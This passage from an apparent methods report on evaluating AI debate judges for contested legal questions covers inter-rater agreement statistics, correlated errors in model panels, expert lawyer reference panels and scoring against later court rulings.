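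The agreement score of 0.10 for legal meaning is a problem for the paraphrase test described earlier, in which two lawyers check that a reworded question still means the same in law. Two of the five students in Quebec were regularly stricter than the other three. One pair of lawyers might therefore reject half the paraphrases that another pair approves, so the evaluator should report how often the two lawyers doing the check disagreed.

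### Why finer categories can lower agreement

Judges may agree on the answer but draw the line between "clearly" and "probably" in different places. In the second set of disputes, kappa was 0.88. Suppose each judge had instead chosen among "clearly not covered", "probably not covered", "probably covered" and "clearly covered", using each 25 times. On the 94 disputes where they agreed before, they choose the same strength 54 times and different strengths 40 times. On the other six, both say "probably", but for opposite answers. Exact agreement is now 54% and chance agreement is 25%, so kappa falls to 0.29/0.75, or 0.39, even though neither judge has changed sides on any dispute.

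Alpha can count near misses as partial agreement. If we number the four answers from 1 to 4 and measure disagreement by squared difference, the judges are one step apart on 46 disputes, so D_o is 0.46. D_e for random pairs is about 2.5, which gives an alpha of 0.82. Most of the apparent drop in agreement came from counting "clearly covered" and "probably covered" as a complete disagreement.

Finer categories don't always reduce agreement. The students in Quebec agreed more when sorting clauses into 18 kinds than when rating readability on four levels, probably because lawyers learn to tell an exclusion from a definition but aren't taught what counts as "easier to read". For a debate judge, whether something is "covered" is a clearer question than whether "the other answer is defensible", so the evaluator should expect lower agreement on the second and calculate it separately.

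### Models that agree about the same things

Panels of models can produce far higher agreement figures. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses 74 questions from Brazil's exams for selecting court judges, including some that ask the candidate to write a complete judgment. Four leading models from three companies graded the answers of 23 models. The graders' agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.984 out of a possible 1.

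W measures how closely several judges agree on a ranking. If m judges rank n systems, and S is the sum of squared differences between each system's total rank and the average total, then

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

The four graders agreed almost perfectly on which of the 23 models were better overall. Each model was ranked by its average score over 74 questions. These averages ranged from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10, so many of the comparisons were easy. Averaging also cancels out disagreements about individual answers, which an evaluator of debates needs to know about.

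Judges can agree on how to rank outputs and still disagree on how to score them. In the study of human rights cases, the three students ranked the three prompts in the same order, but when they scored how thoroughly the model had handled each step, from 1 to 5, their alpha was only 0.09.

Pires and colleagues also gave their graders official marking schemes. All four graders gave nearly full marks to answers written by another model that could see the scheme. This suggests that the graders can apply a marking scheme, but nobody has one for the trampoline question. Pires and colleagues warn that "agreement is not the same as correctness", and they did not compare the grades with human ones.

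Raina and colleagues compared three model judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the students. The models agreed with one another on thoroughness much more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09, but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, between 0.16 and 0.33. The researchers conclude that the models were consistent with a pattern they shared rather than with human judgment. However, the students barely agreed among themselves, so their average was noisy, and even an excellent judge's scores might have correlated with it only modestly.

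### How many judges a panel is worth

Shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. Suppose K judges are each wrong with probability ε, and let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors. A single judge's error has variance v = ε(1 − ε). The share of the panel that is wrong then has variance

[Kv + K(K − 1)rv] / K² = v[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

With n fully independent judges the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

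n = K / [1 + (K − 1)r]

If the errors of n judges have a pairwise correlation of r, the panel is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Seven judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 1.75 independent judges. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. The formula describes how much the panel's average error varies and doesn't give the probability that the majority is right.

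Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, show that shared errors can remove almost all the benefit of adding judges. They tested 16 small language models as judges of whether answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions were correct, with the right answer supplied. They then formed all ten possible three-member juries from the five best models, with each jury deciding by majority vote. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best jury 89.61%. If three judges with about 89% accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 97% of the time. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and the tasks had an answer key, so the effect may be larger or smaller for leading models judging legal debates.

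An evaluator of contested questions has a more basic difficulty, because measuring r requires knowing which verdicts are wrong. Agreement alone doesn't reveal it. Two judges disagree on a two-way question exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If both have the error rate ε and they agree on a share a of the questions, it follows that

r = 1 − (1 − a) / [2ε(1 − ε)]

Here is what 94% agreement between every pair in a panel of seven could mean:

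| Share of each judge's verdicts that are wrong | Error correlation | The seven judges count as |
|---|---|---|
| About 3% | About 0 | About 7 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 1.1 |

The same level of agreement could come from seven independent judges who are nearly always right, or from seven who all give the same answers and are right half the time. On the split appellate cases described earlier, models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers and with the courts on about half. If the courts were right, the formula gives an error correlation between 0.40 and 0.58, and seven such models would be equivalent to about two independent judges.

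The evaluator can measure r on the altered policies that mention play equipment, which have an answer key, but the result may not hold for the contested questions. It is safer to choose judges with different training and backgrounds, and to look closely at any question on which all the models agree and the people don't.

### People and models on panels

Carro and colleagues tested panels of both people and models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about ten scientific and technological developments, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Each of the 507 human judges chose a statement, read a debate or went through a consultancy, then chose again. About half of these judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

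| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, one judge, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
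| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

After correction for multiple tests, the only statistically significant gains were for a single judge after debate on the same point, for majority voting and for weighted voting (p = 0.028 for each). The single-judge result needs some caution because those judges started below 50%, so guessing after the debate would also have raised their score to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 people, and at that size their final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing (p ≈ 0.18) or than the 48.8% after consultancy (p ≈ 0.25).

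The voting results are stronger, since 65.3% accuracy is hard to explain by guessing. However, Carro and colleagues got these results by combining the verdicts of people who had judged debates in the other conditions, not by running a separate voting experiment. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, so weighted voting was right in only two more groups than plain majority voting.

Giving more weight to confident judges might help. Among people who judged a debate on the same point, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. But an evaluator without an answer key can't check whether confident judges are also more accurate on contested legal questions, where they may not have noticed the other reading.

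Panels of models gained much less. Carro and colleagues gave each model judge a true or a false belief about the topic, then formed panels of three or seven. Half the panels had a majority of one for the true belief, and the other half had a majority of one for the false belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debate raised the accuracy of majority voting from 50.5% to 53.8% and of weighted voting from 52.5% to 55.3%, but neither gain was significant. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. The design keeps these figures near 50%, because a panel that votes according to its assigned beliefs will be wrong half the time. The results illustrate correlated error well but are a poor guide to how an ordinary panel of models would perform.

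### Votes before and after discussion

Discussion affected panels of identical models and panels of mixed models differently. In panels of three identical models, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer in 25.1% of cases, and judges in the majority did so in 8.2%. When these panels had to reach a consensus, the minority adopted the majority's answer in 53.8% of cases, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022).

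In uniform panels, minority judges gave up correct answers more often than mistaken ones. The rates were 25.8% and 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% and 8.6% in panels of seven. This happened even though the correct minority judges were, on average, more confident than the mistaken ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that this result could count against the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the difference was not significant when they allowed for the confidence of both sides (p = 0.22), and they acknowledge that the models may simply have held more firmly to the false beliefs they were given.

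The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models from several developers. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of minority judges gave up a correct answer and 27.8% gave up a mistaken one, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). This is the study's one clear gain for a panel of models. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, such as different ages and occupations, so the gain may have come from the personas or from the mix of models. Voting without discussion might have done as well, but nobody tested it in mixed panels.

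Laddha and colleagues also let groups of three small models criticise one another's verdicts and revise their own over up to five rounds. Every group ended up less accurate than its best member alone. The researchers think a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the models little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread. Lawyers discussing the trampoline policy would have more to talk about, and one might point out a clause the others had missed.

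Discussion can improve a verdict, but it makes the verdicts unsuitable for measuring how often judges agree independently. Suppose seven judges split 4–3 on every question. On each question, only 9 of the 21 possible pairs of judges agree (43%), which is less than the 50% expected if they voted at random. If they then talk until the minority gives in, they agree on everything and alpha is 1. The final votes are no longer seven independent readings of the debate, because three of them depend on the other four. Only verdicts recorded before the discussion can show whether judges reach the same answer by themselves.

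An evaluator who wants the benefits of discussion should collect a private verdict from each judge before the discussion and another after it, and calculate agreement from the earlier verdicts. Judges who change their minds should say why. The evaluator can check a reason like "I had overlooked the rule that ambiguity counts against the insurer" against the packet. If the only reason is "Everyone else seemed sure", the judge should probably have kept the original verdict.

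## Comparing verdicts with a panel of lawyers

Debate judges can agree with one another and still overlook something that any insurance lawyer would notice. To check for this, the evaluator can put the same questions to lawyers who have nothing to do with the debates. Their answers show whether the profession would give the same verdict, or at least take it seriously. They aren't an answer key, because the evaluator deliberately chose questions on which lawyers disagree.

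### Choosing the lawyers

The evaluator should first match the lawyers to the field, since a tax lawyer is not an expert on what "Insured performs landscaping" covers. This is difficult in the invented study because its nine lawyers answer questions about statutes, contracts and insurance policies. Each lawyer can rate how well they know the law behind each question, and the evaluator can then repeat the analysis without the answers lawyers gave on unfamiliar law. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a study of 16 contract law professors, and the results hardly changed.

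Lawyers in the same field also interpret the same text differently. Some start from dictionaries, others from the purpose of the document, and some are quicker than others to call a policy ambiguous and interpret it in the policyholder's favor. Their usual clients may matter too. Suppose each lawyer who acts for policyholders has an 80% chance of answering "covered", and each lawyer who acts for insurers has a 20% chance. A panel of six policyholders' lawyers and three insurers' lawyers would produce a majority for "covered" 78% of the time, compared with 22% if the numbers were reversed.

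A panel with three lawyers from each side and three from neither avoids the most obvious bias. The evaluator should decide on the panel's composition before seeing any verdicts and publish how each group voted.

Research on exam grading gives a rough idea of how many lawyers to recruit. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. If r is the reliability of one grader, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k graders:

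R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.58, the reliability R is 0.81 for three graders, 0.93 for nine and 0.96 for 17, so most of the gain comes from the first few graders. A panel voting on contested questions will probably be less reliable than this. If 60% of all qualified lawyers would answer "not covered", a panel of nine drawn at random would have a majority for "covered" 27% of the time, and two such panels would reach opposite majorities on 39% of such questions. Even a panel of 25 would have a majority for "covered" 15% of the time.

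### Collecting their answers

In the invented study, the lawyers already answer separately and see no debates or verdicts. The evaluator should also give them the same instruction the debate judge gets, ask for their answers and reasons in separate fields, and save all the responses before comparing any of them with the verdicts.

Hiding the AI verdicts from the panel is essential because, according to Nagl, graders tend to move towards a grade they have already seen. This tendency would inflate the measured agreement between the panel and the AI.

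An experiment with US federal judges shows why the evaluator should record the answer separately from the reasons. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) varied the defendant's personal characteristics and a weak precedent in a simulated war crimes appeal. The rates at which the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Yet in their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. An evaluator who read only those reasons would have been wrong about what influenced the decisions.

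The lawyers' confidence also provides information that their votes leave out. Suppose five lawyers answer "not covered" and are 55% sure, while four answer "covered" and are 95% sure. The majority is for "not covered", but the panel's average probability for "covered" is 67%.

### Whether the lawyers should read the debate

A debate judge reads the packet and the debate, while the lawyers in the invented study read only the packet. If a debater points out a clause that most of the lawyers missed, the judge may reach a better verdict than the panel's, which the evaluator will count as an error. The judge-alone condition avoids this problem because its judge reads exactly what the lawyers read. Scoring against this panel could therefore understate the benefit of debate.

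Giving the lawyers the debate would put them in the same position as the judge, but they might then fall for the same misleading argument. Legal training doesn't protect them from every influence of this kind. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) summarises research which found that legal professionals, including court judges, are susceptible to the order in which they hear the evidence and to being asked for an evaluation partway through. The second effect also rules out the compromise of having the same lawyers answer from the packet, read the debate and then answer again, because their first answer could affect their second.

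Using two panels is safer. The main panel reads only the packet and serves as the reference for all conditions. A second panel, chosen in the same way, also reads the debate. Suppose the main panel votes 7–2 for "not covered", the second votes 6–3 for "covered", and the debate judge also answers "covered". The debate may have supplied a good reason that the main panel missed, or it may have misled the second panel and the judge in the same way.

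To tell these apart, the evaluator can ask the six lawyers which point decided their vote, write that point in one plain sentence, and give the sentence and the packet to other lawyers who have seen neither the debate nor the votes. If most of the new lawyers also answer "covered", the point is persuasive without the debater's presentation. Both groups could still be wrong about how much weight the point deserves.

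### Scoring against the majority

The simplest score is the share of questions on which the verdict matches the panel's majority. Suppose every question in the invented study splits the nine lawyers 7–2. The debate verdict matches the majority on 144 of the 200 questions, or 72%, with a 95% interval of about 66% to 78%. The judge alone matches it on 132, or 66%.

A score of 72% is hard to interpret without knowing how well the lawyers do by the same measure. On each question, seven of the nine lawyers are in the majority, so an average panel member agrees with the majority 7/9 of the time, or 78%. The debate judge scores slightly lower, although 78% is just inside the interval around its score.

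Evaluators can easily make the judge look better by comparing its agreement with the panel's majority to the lawyers' agreement with one another. Lawyers tend to agree with the majority more often than with each other. When a panel splits 7–2, 78% of the lawyers agree with the majority, but only 61% of the possible pairs agree (22 of 36). A judge that agrees with the majority on 72% of such questions does worse than the lawyers by the same measure, but seems to outperform them if the evaluator reports only the 61%. Nagl finds that such mismatched comparisons are common in studies of legal graders.

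Each lawyer's own vote also counts toward the majority they are scored against. When the panel splits 7–2, this makes no difference, because removing one vote can't change the result. When it splits 5–4, lawyers match the full panel's majority 56% of the time on average. If the evaluator compares each lawyer with the other eight, the five in the majority face a 4–4 tie and the other four face a 5–3 majority against them. Counting a tie as half a match, the average falls to 28%. The evaluator should leave out each lawyer's own vote when scoring them, and score the debate judge against the same sets of eight.

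The evaluator also wants to know whether debate helped. The two conditions cover the same questions, so what matters is where they differ:

| | Judge alone matches | Judge alone misses |
|---|---|---|
| Debate matches | 112 | 32 |
| Debate misses | 20 | 36 |

Debate gained 32 matches and lost 20. If it had no effect on agreement, gains and losses would be equally likely. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results like these, compares the difference with its expected random variation:

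z = (32 − 20) / √(32 + 20) ≈ 1.66

This gives p ≈ 0.10, or about 0.13 with an exact calculation. The result leans towards debate but doesn't establish that debate improves agreement with the panel. If the true rates of gain and loss matched the observed 16% and 10%, the evaluator would need about 560 questions for an 80% chance of getting p below 0.05. The evaluator would also need to compare debate with consultancy in the same way before crediting any improvement to the opposing debater.

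The 56 misses aren't equally serious. In each, two lawyers gave the same answer as the judge, and others may have marked that answer as defensible. Suppose at least five of the nine lawyers accepted the judge's answer as defensible in 40 of the 56 misses after debate, and in 44 of the 68 misses when the judge decided alone. Most of the panel would then reject only 16 debate verdicts (8%) and 24 judge-alone verdicts (12%).

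German examination law distinguishes between whether an answer is acceptable and how well it is argued. Nagl explains that an examiner may not mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong because it differs from the model answer, but may give fewer points to a solution with a weak argument. An evaluator could treat verdicts the same way, first deciding whether the panel accepts the answer and then rating the argument for it.

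### Scoring against the spread of votes

Majority scoring treats a 5–4 vote like a 9–0 vote. If one of the five changes their mind, the label flips and a verdict that matched it no longer does, though the panel has hardly changed. Majority scoring also ignores the four dissenters' views, even though their reasons may be as good as the majority's.

To keep that information, the evaluator can compare the judge's probability with the panel's votes. Let q be the share of lawyers who answer "not covered" and p the judge's probability for the same answer. The distance (p − q)² is 0 when the judge's probability equals the panel's split. Here are three judges on a question where the panel votes 5–4 for "not covered", so q is 56%:

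| Judge's probability for "not covered" | Majority scoring | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Match | 0.156 |
| 60% | Match | 0.002 |
| 45% | Miss | 0.011 |

The judge at 45% is much closer to the panel than the judge at 95%, but majority scoring rewards only the second.

The judge's confidence can change the result of the invented study. Suppose the debate judge is 95% sure of every verdict. On questions that split the panel 7–2, with a match rate of 72%, its average squared distance from the panel's split is 0.170. If it were 70% sure each time, the distance would be 0.068. The overconfident judge does worse than a judge who answers 50% to every question, whose distance would be 0.077.

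Models may well be overconfident in this way. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas and disputed causes. Where they had human votes, they mostly kept only questions on which no more than 70% of people chose the same answer. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but tended to take a side when they judged two answers or a debate, even though the prompt allowed a tie. In debates, the judge also tended to keep its initial view. The models are now old and the questions weren't legal, so these results give an evaluator reason to measure the problem but can't be used to estimate its size.

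One objection to scoring against the votes is that nine votes are weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks. A 5–4 vote for "not covered" is compatible with anything from 21% to 86% of all qualified lawyers giving that answer. The score is therefore more useful as an average over many questions than for any single one.

The other objection is that legal philosophers disagree about whether the lawyers' votes should affect a judge's confidence. On Dworkin's view, a judge who has found a decisive argument should be 95% sure, however the lawyers vote. Hart's view is that a near-even vote suggests both answers are open, so a judge who reports 95% has misdescribed the law. Evaluators who score against the votes should therefore say whether they expect the judge to predict the panel's votes or to answer the legal question.

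### Rating the reasons

Lawyers can also rate the judge's reasoning, which gives some credit to a good argument for the answer they rejected. But they may rate an argument more highly because they like its conclusion. The evaluator can avoid this bias by comparing reasons only where the verdicts are the same. In the invented study, both conditions gave the same verdict on 148 questions (the 112 that both matched and the 36 that both missed). For each of these, the evaluator can show lawyers the two sets of reasons side by side, without labels, and ask which they would rather sign.

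Choosing between two texts may also be easier than scoring each one. Nagl describes an experiment called JudgmentBench, in which practising attorneys assessed answers at three levels of quality. Their rankings correlated 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they scored answers against a list of criteria. But the researchers created the levels by prompting a model to write better or worse answers, and real arguments may be harder to rank. A preference also doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected text, so lawyers should mark any legal error they notice in either one.

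Salinas and colleagues used paired comparisons where there was no answer key. Sixteen contract law professors wrote answers to questions that students might ask in office hours, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered them too. In 2,918 blind comparisons, the professors chose which answer they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI answer 75% of the time.

Salinas and colleagues take agreement among the professors as evidence that they were applying a shared professional standard. When two professors compared the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a colleague, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% on hypothetical cases. The evidence is stronger for policy questions. On hypotheticals, the professors preferred Gemini 74% of the time, and two people who each chose it at that rate without comparing the answers would agree about 62% of the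 time, only slightly less than the observed 65%. Yet hypotheticals are the category that most resembles contested questions of legal meaning.

A shared standard can also include irrelevant preferences. Longer answers won more often in this study, although length and other measurable style features explained only part of the AI advantage. An evaluator comparing reasons given before and after a debate should keep them the same length.

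The ratings measure whether lawyers respect the judge's justification for its verdict. Even excellent reasons don't show how the judge reached that verdict, since a model's stated reasons may be as incomplete as those of the court judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment. To find out what influenced the verdict, the evaluator needs the earlier tests, which change one feature of the debate at a time.

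### Letting a model stand in for a lawyer

Nine lawyers spending half an hour each per question would need a total of 900 hours to answer 200 questions, not counting the time to rate reasons. Researchers have therefore tested whether a model can do some of a legal expert's work.

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, built a benchmark from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich and needed a model to grade other models' answers to the open questions. Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote a grading prompt and refined it in a pilot with GPT-4o. They then compared candidate graders with three human experts, using the alternative annotator test that Calderon and colleagues had proposed. It works as follows:

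1. Leave out one expert.
2. On each answer, check whether the model's grade or the missing expert's grade is closer to the grades of the remaining experts. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model's share of these comparisons is as high as the missing expert's, less a small allowance because a model costs less than an expert.
4. Repeat this for every expert. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

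GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all passed. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, also passed as a pair when Fan and colleagues used the lower of their two grades. For the benchmark itself, Fan and colleagues used the lowest grade from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, partly to limit any bias towards answers from a grader's own model family.

The test compares the model with the experts, so it gets easier to pass as the experts disagree more. If the experts graded at random, almost any model would pass given enough answers. Fan and colleagues' three experts agreed only moderately (Nagl reports a weighted kappa of 0.49), and a panel judging contested questions might agree less.

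The result can also depend on the size of the allowance. Suppose the evaluator tests the debate judge in the invented study, and the judge's misses are unrelated to any one lawyer's. The judge would be at least as close as a typical lawyer to the other eight lawyers on 78% of questions, and the typical lawyer would be at least as close as the judge on 84%, a gap of 6 percentage points. With an allowance of 10 points, the judge fails, because 200 questions are too few to show that the true gap is under 10 points (p ≈ 0.16). With an allowance of 20 points, it passes easily. The evaluator should choose the allowance in advance and report the gap along with the result.

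A model that passes with one panel may fail with another. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested GPT-4o, one of the models that passed in Zurich, on three model-written judgments from a Polish exam for members of the public-procurement appeals board. It reports that GPT-4o was far more generous than the examining committee, especially in scoring the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic, even though it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. According to Nagl, GPT-4o gave the three judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed them all. The sample is tiny, but the errors were large.

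Human experts may be more consistent when answers are broken into smaller pieces. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they review an answer and learned that they usually check it one assertion at a time. Their system has a model split an answer into self-contained pieces of information, called "Legal Data Points", and label each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It also adds any important point that the answer missed. When lawyers reviewed answers with these points shown, their agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88, according to Nagl.

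Both studies concern grading. Fan and colleagues' graders had a professor's reference answer for each question, and the prompt rewarded answers that followed the reference answer's structure. In one of LeMAJ's examples, the question is about a contract's payment terms, and the reviewer can look up that the customer has 45 days to pay an invoice. Neither result shows that a model can replace a lawyer when the meaning is contested, as in the trampoline question.

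LeMAJ's method could still help a panel find out where its members disagree. The evaluator could split the reasons for "not covered" into points such as "the policy does not define landscaping", "Webster's defines it by changes to the plant cover" and "a trampoline is play equipment". All nine lawyers might accept every point and still vote 7–2 because they weigh the points differently. High agreement on the points would then show that the lawyers accept the same evidence, even though they still disagree about what the policy means.

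Replacing lawyers with models could also remove the minority views the evaluator wants to hear. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which 26 model judges assessed an issue that the grading rules did not settle. Twenty-two gave scores in or near the majority reading of three human examiners, and none reproduced the minority reading, although it was defensible. A model panel with the same bias would make a question that splits lawyers 5–4 look nearly unanimous.

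### Students, professors and court judges

The invented study uses lawyers, but an evaluator might instead recruit law students, professors or court judges. Two replications by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran show how much that choice can matter.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 federal court judges. GPT-4o followed the precedent and was unaffected by how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Law students had done much the same, but the court judges had done the opposite. Prompts designed to make GPT-4o decide more like a court judge did not work. An evaluator would therefore have concluded that GPT-4o responded to the case as experts do if the panel were law students, but not if it were court judges.

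Posner and Saran's second replication, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case that depended on which state's law applied. Some judges decided under Wyoming's rule, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened, and others under South Dakota's standard, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case (*OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*). Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both parties lived.

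Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that, by that measure, the court judges followed the law in 52% of cases and GPT-5 in all of them. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and GPT-4.1 only 50%. GPT-5 therefore agreed completely with the researchers' reading of the law, but would agree with a randomly chosen court judge only about half the time. GPT-4.1's score was close to the court judges', but that doesn't mean it made the same decisions, since two people who each follow the law in half their cases could disagree in every one.

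Posner and Saran argue that the court judges' willingness to depart from rules is a strength, because applying rules strictly sometimes produces a bad result. A standard like South Dakota's also leaves more room for judgment than a fixed rule. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their first study's argument that GPT must be the worse judge because it decided like the students, unless students judge better than professionals. But this assumes that professional court judges set the standard, and the evaluator has to decide whether they do. According to a Washington Post comment excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the same result is a sign of either human fallibility or superior wisdom.

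The accident case gives only weak support to the wisdom explanation. Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy for a party affected the decisions, so the court judges don't seem to have bent the law to help the more deserving side. In their summary, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, posted by Lutzi (2023), they report that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to follow the older rule about where the accident happened. That looks more like habit than a considered exception, though the judges may have had reasons that the experiment did not test. Posner himself said in a 2026 lecture that the court judges occasionally made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

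An evaluator should always say who was on the panel, not just report agreement with "experts". Readers can assess a claim like "The verdict matched the majority of nine practising lawyers on 72% of questions", and they can ask whether nine court judges would have answered differently. If the aim is to predict rulings, current or former court judges are the better panel. If it is to find the answer that the legal materials best support, specialists who have more time than a busy judge may be a better choice.

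### What agreement with lawyers establishes

High agreement with a well-chosen panel is good evidence that a verdict is professionally acceptable, meaning that a lawyer could give the same advice without embarrassment and the losing side would recognise the argument as a legal one. The share of verdicts that most panellists accept as defensible is a more direct measure of this than the share that match the majority's verdict. In the invented study, the share accepted as defensible was 92% after debate and 88% for the judge alone.

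Lawyers can share an error, so a verdict they find acceptable may still be wrong. Suppose each question has a right answer and the panel's majority finds it 90% of the time. A debate judge who is always right will match the majority on 90% of questions. A judge who always gives the majority's answer will match it on 100% but be right on only 90%. Ranking the judges by agreement with the majority would therefore put the less accurate one first.

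Experts can be wrong together. Spamann and Klöhn surveyed law professors, who predicted that the precedent would influence the court judges more than the defendant's characteristics would, but the experiment found the opposite. The result could correct the professors because they were predicting behaviour, but no experiment would have exposed a shared misreading of a statute.

A panel is also limited by what its members can work out in the time they have. Debate is meant to help people judge answers they couldn't have found alone, but lawyers who answer from the packet don't have that help. If two debaters uncover a correct reading that depends on how 40 clauses fit together, a panel with half an hour per question may vote 9–0 against it. Before counting a debate verdict like this as an error, the evaluator should have lawyers examine the reasoning step by step, with as long as they need.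 If the lawyers find a mistake, the judge was probably wrong. If they find none but still reject the conclusion, the panel can't settle whether the verdict is correct.

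## Comparing verdicts with later court rulings

A court has to decide the case in front of it, even if a panel of lawyers would stay divided indefinitely. Its ruling gives the evaluator an answer from outside the study. The comparison is fair only if the model can't have read the ruling. According to Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, the gold standard for testing any forecaster is to ask questions that are still open, wait for the outcomes, and then score the answers. The wait for a ruling can last months or years.

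### Recording verdicts before the court rules

The evaluator can set up the comparison like this:

1. Write a rule for choosing cases, such as every pending appeal in three named courts that depends on the meaning of a disputed phrase, and take every case that fits.
2. Decide how each possible outcome will count, including partial and procedural ones.
3. Choose simple baselines, such as always predicting that the court will reverse the lower court.
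4. Turn off web search, and give the judge only the packet and any debate or consultancy.
5. Store each verdict with its probability, reasons, date and model version where the evaluator can't alter it.
6. After the rulings, have lawyers who haven't seen the verdicts record what each court decided.

A small test shows why the second step matters. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a bank robbery used a "geofence" warrant, which made Google hand over location records for phones that had been near the bank. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes giving three legal AI products the same briefs and argument transcript and asking each to decide the case as the US Supreme Court would. The results came out on June 17, before the ruling, so that nobody could suspect the products had read it. All three predicted that the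 Court would reverse the decision against Chatrie, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. By contrast, the Associated Press thought after the oral argument that the Court seemed inclined to allow such warrants, according to Feldman (2026) in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*.

On June 29 the Court ruled 6–3 that the police had carried out a search. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) describes the ruling as reversing the lower court, while the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court finds geofence warrants constitute a search under Fourth Amendment* says the justices vacated its decision. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains that the majority did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent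 that question back, so Chatrie could still lose. The AI products had predicted that the Court would object to the warrant process itself, especially the lack of judicial oversight in its later stages. They scored three out of three on the direction of the ruling, none out of three on the vote count, and at best half marks on the reason. An evaluator who chose among these measures after the ruling could report anything from full marks to zero.

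For a dispute like the trampoline one, the evaluator could fix these rules in advance:

| What the court does | How it counts |
|---|---|
| Adopts one reading of the phrase | Score the verdict against it |
| Calls the phrase ambiguous and rules against the insurer for that reason | Score as "covered", but list separately |
| Decides for one side on another ground | Leave out and report the number |
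| Sends the case back without choosing a reading | Wait until a date fixed in advance, then leave out |

Snell's own case belongs in the third row. His insurer won, but the appeals court based its decision on his application for the policy, which counted as part of the contract. In it, Snell had said he did not build or install recreational or playground equipment. An evaluator who looked only at the winner would mark every "not covered" verdict as correct, although the court never decided what "landscaping" means. A packet with only the policy wording and the facts of the job would also have lacked the application.

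### Why disguising an old case isn't enough

Old cases already have rulings to compare verdicts with, but models may have seen those rulings in training. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme changed the parties' names in the cases they used because models had almost certainly seen the original opinions, which are free of copyright and available on several websites. Raina and colleagues found in early experiments that models had memorised human rights cases, especially much-discussed ones.

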